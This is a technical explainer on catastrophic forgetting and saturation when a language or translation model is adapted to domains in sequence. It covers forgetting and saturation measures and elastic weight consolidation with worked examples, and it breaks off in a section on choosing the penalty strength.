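# Forgetting and saturation when a language model is adapted to one domain after another: elastic weight consolidation and knowledge distillation

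## Adapting one model to several domains, and how forgetting and saturation are measured

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks one, appends it and predicts again. Developers first train the model on a large, general collection of text. They often then want it to do well on a particular kind of text, such as software manuals, and some months later on another, such as statutes or drug leaflets. Training one model further on several such collections in turn is called sequential domain adaptation.

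When a language model is adapted to one domain after another, training on the new domain tends to damage what the model could do on earlier ones, which is called forgetting. The usual protections against forgetting can restrict the model so much that it no longer learns the new domain well, which is called saturation. Two such protections, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and knowledge distillation (KD), add a penalty to training. EWC penalizes changes to the model's parameters, and KD penalizes changes to its predictions. The model forgets if the penalty is too weak and saturates if it is too strong.

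### What training changes

Whatever a model has learned is in its weights, the numbers it uses to multiply and add its way from the input text to the output probabilities. A small model has a few million of them, a large one many billions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number for how badly the model predicted some text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write the usual loss as the average negative log-probability of the tokens that really came next:

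$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $w_n$ for the $n$-th token and $N$ for the length of the text. A true next token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss (the gradient), moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch of text.

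Pre-training runs this procedure on the large general collection. Fine-tuning continues it from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, more specific set of text. The model contains no record of which weights came from which text, so an update that improves it on statutes can overwrite the weights that made it good at software manuals.

A translation model works the same way but also takes the source sentence $x$ as input. It predicts each target token from $x$ and the target tokens before it, so the loss sums $-\log P_\theta(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x)$ over the tokens $y_j$ of a human translation. Much of the evidence on forgetting and saturation comes from translation models.

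*Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021) describes a domain by its provenance (where the text came from), topic, and genre, which covers style, register and function. Topics and genres overlap, and a sentence can belong to more than one domain, but experiments mostly treat each corpus as a domain. Saunders also points out that two customers may send nearly identical sentences and want different translations of the same term. A model that receives only the sentence cannot satisfy both, so training on the second customer's text will look like forgetting the first, however many weights the model has.

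### Why not retrain on everything

An alternative is to pool the old and new text and retrain from scratch. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describe this as the most common way of taking in substantial new data, and note that each round may cost millions of dollars in computation for a large language model. Translation models are cheaper to train, but Saunders still puts typical training sets at millions of sentence pairs and training times at several days, which is a lot to repeat for every new domain. New domains also keep arriving. For example, the general news translation systems of 2019 did worse than they might have on 2020 news, which was full of coronavirus coverage.

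Sometimes the old text is unavailable, regardless of cost. A team that adapts somebody else's model may never have had its training data, and Chen and colleagues add that privacy rules can forbid collecting or keeping sensitive text (medical and legal text are the natural examples).

Saunders cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on the new domain alone achieved a high proportion of the improvement from full retraining on the combined data, in under one per cent of the time. The practical question is how to keep that speed and improvement without losing performance on the earlier domains.

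### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Suppose a model has to handle domains A, B and C. Ideally, training would minimise the sum of the three losses, $\mathcal{L}_A + \mathcal{L}_B + \mathcal{L}_C$. But by the time the model is trained on C, the text of A and B is unavailable, so the training program can compute only $\mathcal{L}_C$. Plain fine-tuning minimises $\mathcal{L}_C$ alone, so it will change a weight to lower $\mathcal{L}_C$ slightly even if the change raises $\mathcal{L}_A$ a great deal.

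When adapting a model to a new domain greatly reduces its performance on earlier ones, the loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Stability is a model's ability to keep what it learned before, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. The crudest way to increase stability is to stop fine-tuning early, which Saunders notes simply trades performance on the new domain for performance on the old one. Any method that holds the model near its earlier state faces some version of this trade-off.

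Chen and colleagues sort methods for reducing forgetting into three families. Replay mixes stored or regenerated examples from earlier domains into the new training data. This approximately restores the missing loss terms, but requires keeping old text or a way of generating it. Regularisation, which includes both EWC and KD, adds a penalty to the new domain's loss for departing from the earlier model, and can work without old text. The third family gives each domain separate parameters and freezes the rest, which nearly eliminates forgetting, but the model grows and the domains help each other less.

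### Two scores: BLEU and perplexity

Measuring forgetting and saturation requires a score for each domain on test text that the model did not train on. The standard score for translation is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges. It counts how many word sequences in the machine's translation also occur in one or more human reference translations.

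The counting has a safeguard. Take the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven output words occur in the reference, so naive precision is 7/7. BLEU credits a word only as often as it appears in a reference, here twice, and the precision drops to 2/7. The program does this for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, over the whole test set, and obtains four precisions $p_1,\dots,p_4$. It then takes their geometric mean and multiplies by a penalty for brevity:

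$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

where $c$ is the length of the machine's output and $r$ the length of the references. Without the brevity factor a system could score well by outputting only the few words it was sure of. The two-word output "of the" has perfect precision on words and word pairs against references of 16 to 18 words, and the factor multiplies its score by $e^{-7}$, about 0.0009.

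BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100. Even human translators score well below the maximum. On a test of about 500 sentences, Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator's work at 0.3468 against four references and the same work at 0.2571 against two. A BLEU score therefore means little unless compared with another score on the same test set, and a five-point drop on legal text does not represent the same loss of quality as a five-point drop on film subtitles.

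For models that continue text instead of translating it, the usual score is perplexity, the exponential $e^{\mathcal{L}}$ of the loss above. A model with perplexity 20 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as about the roll of a fair 20-sided die. Lower perplexity is better, so a formula written for BLEU will show forgetting as improvement unless its sign is reversed. Perplexity also has no upper limit, so it can double or triple, whereas a model can lose at most 100% of its BLEU score.

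### The forgetting ratio and the saturation ratio

Wu, Liu and Zong (2024), in *F-MALLOC*, adapted a German–English translation model to five domains in turn and proposed a pair of measures for such sequences. Write $a_i^t$ for the score on domain $i$ after the model has finished training on the $t$-th domain. The forgetting ratio at stage $t$ is

$$FR^t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\left(1 - \frac{a_i^t}{a_i^i}\right)$$

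FR is the share of its score that the model has lost on an earlier domain since learning it, averaged over all earlier domains. For each domain, this share is 1 minus the ratio of the current score to the score just after the model learned that domain. FR excludes the newest domain because the model has had no chance to forget it.

The saturation ratio looks at the newest domain only:

$$SR^t = 1 - \frac{a_t^t}{a_t^M}$$

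where $a_t^M$ is the score on domain $t$ of a reference model trained on all the domains mixed together. Wu and colleagues read FR as a measure of stability and SR as a measure of plasticity, with a higher SR meaning less plasticity.

In an invented example, a model learns domains A, B and C in that order. Its score on A falls from 40 just after it learns A to 30 after it learns all three, a loss of 25%. Its score on B falls from 50 to 45, a loss of 10%. FR is the mean of the two losses, 17.5%. The model scores 27 on C and the mixed-domain model scores 30, so SR is $1 - 27/30$, or 10%.

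Dividing each fall in BLEU by the domain's score when it was learned makes domains with different BLEU levels comparable. It also gives low-scoring domains more weight, so a fall from 10 to 5 counts five times as much as a fall from 50 to 45. The sum, as Wu and colleagues write it, starts with the first domain the model was adapted to, so any loss of performance on the general text of pre-training must be reported separately.

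The denominator has a more awkward property. It is the score the method itself achieved, so a domain that the model never learned well offers little to forget. Suppose a second run uses a much stronger penalty from domain B onwards:

| | A: when learned → at the end | B: when learned → at the end | C: at the end | FR | SR | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate penalty | 40 → 30 | 50 → 45 | 27 | 17.5% | 10% | 34.0 |
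| Strong penalty | 40 → 38 | 40 → 38 | 21 | 5% | 30% | 32.3 |

The second run has by far the better FR, but its final translations of B are worse than the first run's (38 against 45). The penalty kept the model from learning B properly, and FR was then measured against a score of 40. The failure on B shows up only in SR at stage two, when B was the newest domain. FR alone is nearly useless for comparing methods, and even FR and SR together should be reported with the final scores and with SR at every stage. Since each penalty strength yields one pair of values, a fair comparison of two methods uses their whole trade-off curves, which show the best combinations of old-domain and new-domain performance that each method reaches as its settings vary.

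Wu and colleagues describe the mixed-domain reference as the upper bound for methods that learn in sequence, but it isn't a strict one. In their own results, a model fine-tuned on the IT domain alone scored 48.80 on IT, against 46.17 for the mixed-domain model. A sequential method that matched the single-domain model would have an SR of about −6%. Presumably the mixed-domain model's weights had to be a compromise between the domains. A small negative SR is therefore unremarkable, and a model with a small positive SR can still fall well short of what it could have learned.

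### Intransigence and backward transfer

The idea behind SR is older than the name. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, studied image classifiers that learn groups of classes in sequence, and called the inability to learn a new task intransigence. Their measure is a difference where SR is a ratio:

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

with $a_{k,k}$ the accuracy on task $k$ just after learning it, and $a_k^*$ the accuracy on that task of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to $k$ together. Divide $I_k$ by $a_k^*$ and the result is SR. In the example, intransigence on C is 3 points, and 3/30 is the 10% from before. One difference remains. The reference of Chaudhry and colleagues contains only the tasks so far, whereas the mixed-domain model of Wu and colleagues contains all of them, including ones the sequential model has yet to meet.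 At the last stage the two coincide.

Chaudhry and colleagues also explain why the two failures usually occur together. A penalty that ties a model closely to its earlier tasks reduces forgetting but raises intransigence, and a weaker penalty does the reverse. They suggest that if forgetting falls only when intransigence rises, either the model's capacity is full or the method uses that capacity badly. The word "saturation" implies the first explanation, but neither SR nor intransigence shows which is correct. A larger model would help in the first case and a better penalty in the second.

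On the forgetting side, the common measure in the wider literature is backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After $T$ tasks it is

$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

where $R_{t,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $t$. In the invented example that is the mean of −10 and −5, or −7.5 points. FR is this quantity with the sign reversed and each term divided by the score when learned. The sign convention of backward transfer leaves room for good news, because learning a later domain can improve an earlier one, and then its term is positive (and the corresponding term of FR negative). In both measures a gain on one domain cancels a loss on another, so an average near zero may conceal a domain in ruins.

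Chaudhry and colleagues measure the loss from the best score the model ever had on a task, instead of the score just after learning it. In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2, measured from the initial 0.7, while their measure gives 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8. FR also uses the score just after learning, so it gives 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

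Forward transfer, usually paired with backward transfer, is easy to confuse with SR. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the term for how well a model does on a task before training on it, compared with a randomly initialised model. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the gain from training on the task, which is the score after training minus the score before. This gain compares the model with its earlier self, while SR compares it with the reference model. If the model in the example scored 12 on C before training on it, it gained 15 points but still fell 10% short of the reference. Kim, Lee and colleagues also show that measured forgetting depends on which part of the model is tested.

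### Loss of plasticity is a different failure

In EWC and KD, saturation comes from a constraint added on purpose, but networks without one can also become worse at learning after long training. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity and demonstrated it on a stream of image tasks that did not get harder over time. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses. With ordinary training, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, a very weak baseline, and some did worse. In a second experiment, a network received new classes five at a time while continuing to train on all the old ones, so forgetting could not explain any loss of accuracy. By the time it had all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% below that of a network retrained from scratch.

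In that work, L2 regularisation, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, preserved the networks' ability to learn, and they were still improving after 5,000 tasks. A penalty on the weights therefore does not necessarily stop a model from learning. This result may not apply to EWC, whose penalty pulls the weights towards their values after the earlier domains.

Language models also become slower to learn new data as training continues, though the decline can take a long time to appear. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn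 Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with model size. Their fitted curve puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights. The three models they also trained on all eight languages mixed together showed the same decline, so it does not require abrupt switches between languages.

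Loss of plasticity is an unlikely cause of saturation in a short sequence of domains, because the model trains on relatively few tokens. The five domains of Wu and colleagues total about 36 million tokens, while a single cycle of the language rotation takes 40 billion, about a thousand times as many. This is less clear for a large language model, which may have been pre-trained on trillions of tokens before its first domain. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that billion-weight models respond less well to fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training.

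SR cannot separate the two causes, because it measures any shortfall against the reference, whatever produced it. Separating them takes a second training run on the same sequence of domains with the penalty switched off. If the model reaches 30 on domain C without the penalty and 27 with it, the penalty caused the three-point loss. Any shortfall that remains without the penalty has some other source, such as weights that long training has made hard to move, or a reference model that had an advantage from the start.

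## How elastic weight consolidation protects weights

Elastic weight consolidation adds an estimate of the loss on earlier domains to the loss on the new one. After the model has learned domain A, the training program records the value of each weight and a number for how strongly the model's predictions on A depend on it. During training on domain B, the program adds a penalty for moving each weight from its recorded value, in proportion to that number.

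Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compared its penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more for A. Large networks have many settings of the weights that perform equally well, so there is probably a good solution for B close to the one for A.

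Their first experiment shows why the stiffness has to vary. A network learned to recognise several versions of handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, it forgot the earlier versions. With equally stiff springs on all weights, it forgot much less but could not learn the next version properly. With stiffness set by importance, it learned the new version and kept the old. In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested shuffled and rotated digits. They also found much less forgetting than with plain training, and slightly slower learning of new tasks.

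### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The penalty comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the texts of the two domains. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B\mid D_A)$$

A team that still had both texts would maximise the left-hand side. On the right, $\log p(D_B\mid\theta)$ is the loss on B, summed over the tokens, with its sign reversed, which the program can compute. The last term does not contain $\theta$, so it does not affect which weights are best. Domain A therefore affects the choice of weights only through $\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$.

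This step requires the two texts to be independent once the weights are fixed. Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues, who brought EWC to translation in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation* (2019), point out that two domains in the same language pair are not independent, because correct translations in one are informative about the other. They argue that the old model already approximates this shared knowledge, so the assumption is reasonable as long as the weights stay near their old values.

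For a neural network nobody can write down $p(\theta\mid D_A)$ exactly. Near the old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, however, a simple approximation works. Training on A stopped at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})+\text{constant}$$

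$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so this quadratic approximation replaces $p(\theta\mid D_A)$ with a Gaussian centred on the old weights. $H$ is its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance. High precision means that the data of A confine a weight to a narrow range.

Two further simplifications make $H$ practical to compute and store. First, EWC replaces $H$ with $N_A F$, which is approximately equal to it near a minimum. Here $N_A$ is the number of training examples in A, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to the weights. $F$ needs only first derivatives, which training already computes, and it is never negative, so the penalty never favors moving away from the weights learned on A. Second,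 EWC keeps only the diagonal of $F$, one number $F_i$ per weight, and ignores interactions between weights. *FGGM* (2026) notes that the memory for the full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the matrix has $10^{18}$ entries.

Write $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\theta_{i,\text{old}}$ for how far weight $i$ has moved from its old value. The EWC loss is then

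$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues write $\lambda/2$ where Thompson and colleagues write $\lambda$, so a penalty strength of 10 in the first convention equals 5 in the second. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is an average over the $N_B$ examples of the new domain, the derivation implies $\lambda=N_A/(2N_B)$. This gives about 450 for the Russian–English data of Thompson and colleagues, which has 730 million English words of general text and 0.81 million of patents. In practice, researchers choose $\lambda$ by trial because it sets the trade-off between forgetting and saturation.

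The penalty pulls weight $i$ back toward its old value with a force of $2\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{i,\text{old}})$, which grows as the weight moves away. The weight stops where this force balances the pull of the new domain's loss. If the new domain pulls equally hard on two weights, the one with a hundredth of the other's Fisher information moves a hundred times as far.

### True and empirical Fisher information

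The definition of $F_i$ contains two averages:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2_{\theta=\theta_{\text{old}}}\right]$$

The outer average runs over inputs $x$ from the old domain. The inner average runs over every output $y$ the model could produce, weighted by the probability that the old model gives it. The squared quantity is the gradient of the output's log-probability with respect to the weight. $F_i$ is large when a small change in the weight would alter the probabilities a lot. Moving the weight by a small amount $\delta$ changes the predictions by about $\tfrac12F_i\delta^2$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

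For example, suppose a model with a single weight $\theta$ gives a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ that the next token is "the". The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ if the token is "the" and $-p$ if it is not. The average of the squared gradients, weighted by the model's probability for each outcome, is the Fisher information $F=p(1-p)$. $F$ is 0.25 when the model is uncertain ($p=0.5$) and 0.0099 when it is confident ($p=0.99$).

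With two possible outputs, the inner average takes two gradients. A translation model outputs a whole sentence, choosing each token from a vocabulary of about 30,000. There are about $10^{89}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, too many to enumerate. Thompson and colleagues therefore used the empirical Fisher, which uses only the output in the training data, the human reference translation, instead of averaging over all outputs. It takes one gradient per sentence pair.

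The empirical version is accurate only if the model's probabilities match how often things really happen. In the one-weight model at $p=0.99$, if "the" turns up 99% of the time, the squared gradients average 0.0099, the same as the true Fisher. If "the" turns up every time, because the model has memorised its training text, the average is $(1-0.99)^2=0.0001$, about a hundredth of the true value. The program can instead draw an output from the model and take the gradient for that output, which gives the true Fisher on average. This takes about as much computation as the empirical version when the model has few possible outputs, but a translation model must also generate the sentence.

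### The procedure for a translation model

Thompson and colleagues trained translation models on news, film subtitles and United Nations documents, depending on the language pair, and adapted them to patent abstracts. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on the general text and keep a copy of its weights.
2. Run the finished model over general-domain sentence pairs, compute the gradient of each reference translation's log-probability, square it, and average the squares for every weight. This gives $F_i$.
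3. Continue training from the same weights on the patents, with the EWC penalty added to the loss.

They computed $F$ for Russian to English using between 500,000 sentences and the full training set of 730 million English words. The amount of data made no meaningful difference to quality on either domain, so they used 500,000 sentences throughout, which took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. They did not report trying fewer, so fewer may be enough. Computing $F$ on sentences held out from training made no meaningful difference either, which suggests that memorisation was not distorting the estimate with this much general text.

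They also divided the $F_i$ by their average to avoid numerical problems with very small numbers. The penalty recovered most of the general-domain quality lost in plain fine-tuning, without reducing quality on patents.

### Squaring gradients in batches

The definition of the Fisher information requires squaring each example's gradient before averaging. But graphics cards process many examples at once, and the usual software returns only the batch's combined gradient, so many implementations square that instead. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found this shortcut in two popular code libraries and thinks it is probably the most common version of EWC in use. Thompson and colleagues used the same shortcut.

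Gradients can cancel if they are averaged before being squared. If two sentences have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight, the mean of the squares is 9, but the square of the mean is 0. Such cancellation is common at a minimum of the loss, where individual gradients scatter around zero. For independent gradients, averaging over a batch of $b$ examples before squaring gives a value that is on average $b$ times too small. The factor is the same for every weight, so a program with batches of 128 can compensate with a $\lambda$ about 128 times larger, but its estimates are noisier because it has fewer squares to average.

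Van de Ven's experiments fit this account. A network learned to classify images in five tasks of two classes each, for digits (Split MNIST) and for photographs (Split CIFAR-10). He tried a wide range of $\lambda$ for each way of computing $F$. The table shows the final accuracy at the best $\lambda$, in per cent:

| How the program computed F | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher, all training images | 99.12 | 84.91 |
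| True Fisher, 500 images | 98.93 | 84.57 |
| One label sampled from the model per image | 99.12 | 83.77 |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.12 | 83.28 |
| Empirical Fisher, squared after batching | 99.11 | 83.38 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 |

Batching barely changed the best accuracy, but it moved the best $\lambda$ by orders of magnitude. A team that copies $\lambda$ from a paper whose code computes $F$ differently could therefore end up with a penalty a hundred times too weak or too strong. Rescaling $F$ to a mean of 1, as Thompson and colleagues did, removes most of that risk.

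Van de Ven also concludes that the true Fisher is substantially better on the harder benchmark, but the evidence for that is weaker. It beats the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 over 30 runs, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. He recommends computing the true Fisher on fewer examples when time is short. That takes little compute with two classes per task, but with a vocabulary of 30,000, each token takes 30,000 gradients. Sampling labels from the model's predictions is the nearest practical equivalent for a language model.

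### Where the model is already certain

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify a problem that a larger $\lambda$ does not fix, because it affects some weights much more than others. A classifier or language model computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible output, and then converts the logits into probabilities $p_k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is

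$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct output a probability near 1, this difference is near zero for every $k$. All the gradients further back in the network contain it as a factor, so they shrink as well. The empirical Fisher information is then tiny for the very weights that make the model confident and correct, and the next domain can overwrite them at little cost.

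Their remedy is to reverse the sign of all the logits, but only while computing $F$. In the one-weight example, the probability of the right answer drops from 0.99 to 0.01 and the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, a network that learned 100 classes and then five groups of 20 reached a final accuracy of 38.2% with the reversed logits and 9.7% with ordinary EWC. In a sequence of four tasks that combine pictures and text, accuracy on judging statements about pairs of photographs started at about 73% with both methods. After two more tasks, it was 66.5% with reversal and 52.1% without. Both versions learned the last task equally well (59.4% and 59.3%), so reversal reduced forgetting without increasing saturation.

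Liu and Chang built their code on one of the two libraries in which van de Ven found the batching shortcut, so ordinary EWC may have done poorly in their tests partly because $F$ was badly scaled. The reversed quantity is also no longer the Fisher information, and the Bayesian derivation does not justify it.

The one-weight model suggests why it might still help. At $p=0.99$, where $\theta$ is about 4.6, the true Fisher of 0.0099 is correct for small movements, since a slight change in $\theta$ barely affects the prediction. But if training on a new domain moves $\theta$ to 0, where $p=0.5$, the divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.64, while the quadratic formula gives 0.10, or 0.001 with the memorised-text Fisher of 0.0001. The penalty is a local approximation, so it can badly underestimate the damage when a weight that looked unimportant moves a long way.

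Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how well Fisher information, $F$, measures the importance of weights by adding random noise to a network that played the video game Breakout and measuring its score. Noise concentrated on weights with low $F$ did less damage than noise spread evenly, so $F$ does contain information about importance. However, noise confined to changes that should have had no effect according to $F$ did as much damage as noise concentrated on low-$F$ weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident that certain weights are unimportant.

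It is unclear how much vanishing gradients matter for text. Liu and Chang tested image models and models that combine images and text, but no text-only models. A language model with a perplexity of 20 typically gives the true next token a probability of around 0.05, so most gradients on ordinary text are far from vanishing. The risk is greater after many passes over a small domain, when the model has partly memorised it. Thompson and colleagues also used label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token a probability somewhat below 1 and so discourages the near-certainty that makes gradients vanish.

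### The third domain and after

With two domains there is one set of old weights to stay close to. Before the model learns domain C there are two: $\theta_A$, from the end of training on A, and $\theta_B$, from the end of training on B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed to keep the weights close to both, with one penalty for each earlier domain:

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta)+\lambda\sum_iF_{A,i}(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2+\lambda\sum_iF_{B,i}(\theta_i-\theta_{B,i})^2$$

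Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts domain A twice. Training on B already included a penalty for leaving $\theta_A$, so $\theta_B$ is a compromise between the two domains, and a further penalty around $\theta_A$ gives A extra influence. He repeated the Taylor expansion for three domains, this time expanding the whole loss from the second stage (the loss on B plus the penalty for A) around its minimum $\theta_B$. The outcome is a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher information of the earlier domains added together:

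$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i(F_{A,i}+F_{B,i})(\theta_i-\theta_{B,i})^2$$

An example with one weight shows the size of the effect. The best value of the weight is 0 for domain A, 1 for B and 2 for C, the losses are equally curved, and $\lambda$ is set so that each earlier domain counts as much as the new one. Training on all three domains together would put the weight at 1. In sequential training, the weight is at 0 after A and 0.5 after B. With a separate penalty for each earlier domain, training on C moves it to the average of 0, 0.5 and 2, which is 0.83 and gives A three times the influence of B. With Huszár's single penalty, which is centred on 0.5 and twice as strong, the weight reaches 1, the same value as in joint training.

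Huszár adds that researchers may never notice the bias if they tune a separate $\lambda$ for each domain, because a larger value for later domains partly cancels it. For teams that want to replace one domain's data later, he also gives a corrected version with one penalty per domain. It moves the centre of each penalty so that the penalties add up to the correct total. In the example, the centre for B moves from 0.5 to 1, B's own best value.

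In 2018, the EWC team published a reply defending the original penalty on empirical grounds. Three of its members also worked on *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018), which tested when each version does better. Huszár's derivation requires training on each domain to reach a minimum, but Schwarz and colleagues suspected that on hard problems it often stops short. They trained a very small network on five versions of the shuffled digits. Separate penalties gave higher accuracy after 500 or 1,000 steps per task. After 10,000 steps, they made it harder to retain the most recent tasks, the bias Huszár predicted. Fine-tuning a language model on a new domain is usually brief, so the case for separate penalties is stronger for language models than Huszár's derivation implies.

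Schwarz and colleagues also proposed a third version, online EWC, which keeps Huszár's single penalty but lets old importance fade. After each domain the program updates a running total:

$$F^*_t=\gamma F^*_{t-1}+F_t$$

Here $F_t$ is the Fisher information of the domain just learned and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. While the model learns the next domain, the penalty uses $\gamma F^*_t$, the running total scaled down by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the first of five domains keeps 81% of its original importance while the model trains on the fifth. With $\gamma=0.7$ it keeps 24%. Without decay, the total keeps growing until most weights are too constrained to learn anything new. Decay lets the model gradually forget some of what it learned in the oldest domains so that it can keep learning new ones.

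They also rescale each domain's $F$ before adding it, so that a domain with large gradients does not dominate the total. In their game-playing networks, the more deterministically a network behaved, the larger its Fisher information was. Liu and Chang describe the opposite for classifiers, where greater confidence goes with smaller Fisher information. In both cases, the overall size of $F$ depends on more than the domain's importance. Rescaling corrects the imbalance between domains but not between weights within one domain.

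Schwarz and colleagues compared the versions on 50 handwritten alphabets, learned in sequence. After one pass, average accuracy was 26% with plain fine-tuning, 67% with separate penalties and 70% with online EWC. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation between orderings of the alphabets. Online EWC had a clearer advantage in Liu and Chang's experiments, with 27.0% on the Tiny-ImageNet sequence compared with 9.7% for ordinary EWC.

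Neither version avoided saturation when the tasks were very different. On a sequence of Atari games, networks trained with either penalty scored only about half as much on the newest game as a network trained on that game alone, while plain fine-tuning scored 98% to 125% as much. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the accumulation of penalties, but it was about as large after one earlier game as after five, so a single penalty was evidently enough to cause it.

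### Storage

During training, EWC stores each weight's current value, old value and Fisher information. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number, the old values and Fisher information take up 28 gigabytes. After training, the program can discard them along with the penalty, so the adapted model is no larger or slower than before.

Separate penalties need an old value and a Fisher value for each weight and each earlier domain, which takes 112 gigabytes by the time the same model starts its fifth domain. In the alphabet experiment, Schwarz and colleagues count 217,000 parameters for the plain network, 446,000 for online EWC and 11.1 million for separate penalties. The 11.1 million is about 51 times the size of the plain network, which matches the weights plus one Fisher value per weight for each of the 50 alphabets. Also storing the old weights for every alphabet would roughly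 double it.

This growth is avoidable. A sum of two parabolas is another parabola, so the program can merge the penalties for A and B into one, with the two Fisher values added and the centre at their weighted average:

$$\theta_{i,\text{centre}}=\frac{F_{A,i}\,\theta_{A,i}+F_{B,i}\,\theta_{B,i}}{F_{A,i}+F_{B,i}}$$

The merged penalty has exactly the same effect as the separate ones and takes up 28 gigabytes regardless of the number of earlier domains. After merging, a team can no longer change the penalty strength of one earlier domain or remove that domain.

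## Why one penalty strength cannot suit every domain

A team has to choose λ however it stores its penalties. A few losses simple enough to solve by hand illustrate what that choice can and cannot do. Each loss is quadratic in one or two weights, so EWC's quadratic approximation is exact, and any damage comes from a conflict between the domains or from keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information. With the penalty multiplied by λ/2, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues write it, λ = 1 gives an earlier domain the same influence as the new one when both have equal amounts of text.

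### One weight, two domains

Suppose the model has one weight. The old domain's loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, lowest at 0, and the new domain's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, lowest at 1. Both curve equally, and the Fisher information is 1. EWC minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$$

and the slope, $\theta-1+\lambda\theta$, is zero at $\theta=1/(1+\lambda)$. The excess loss is the amount by which a domain's loss exceeds its own minimum:

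| λ | Final weight | Excess loss, old domain | Excess loss, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.281 |

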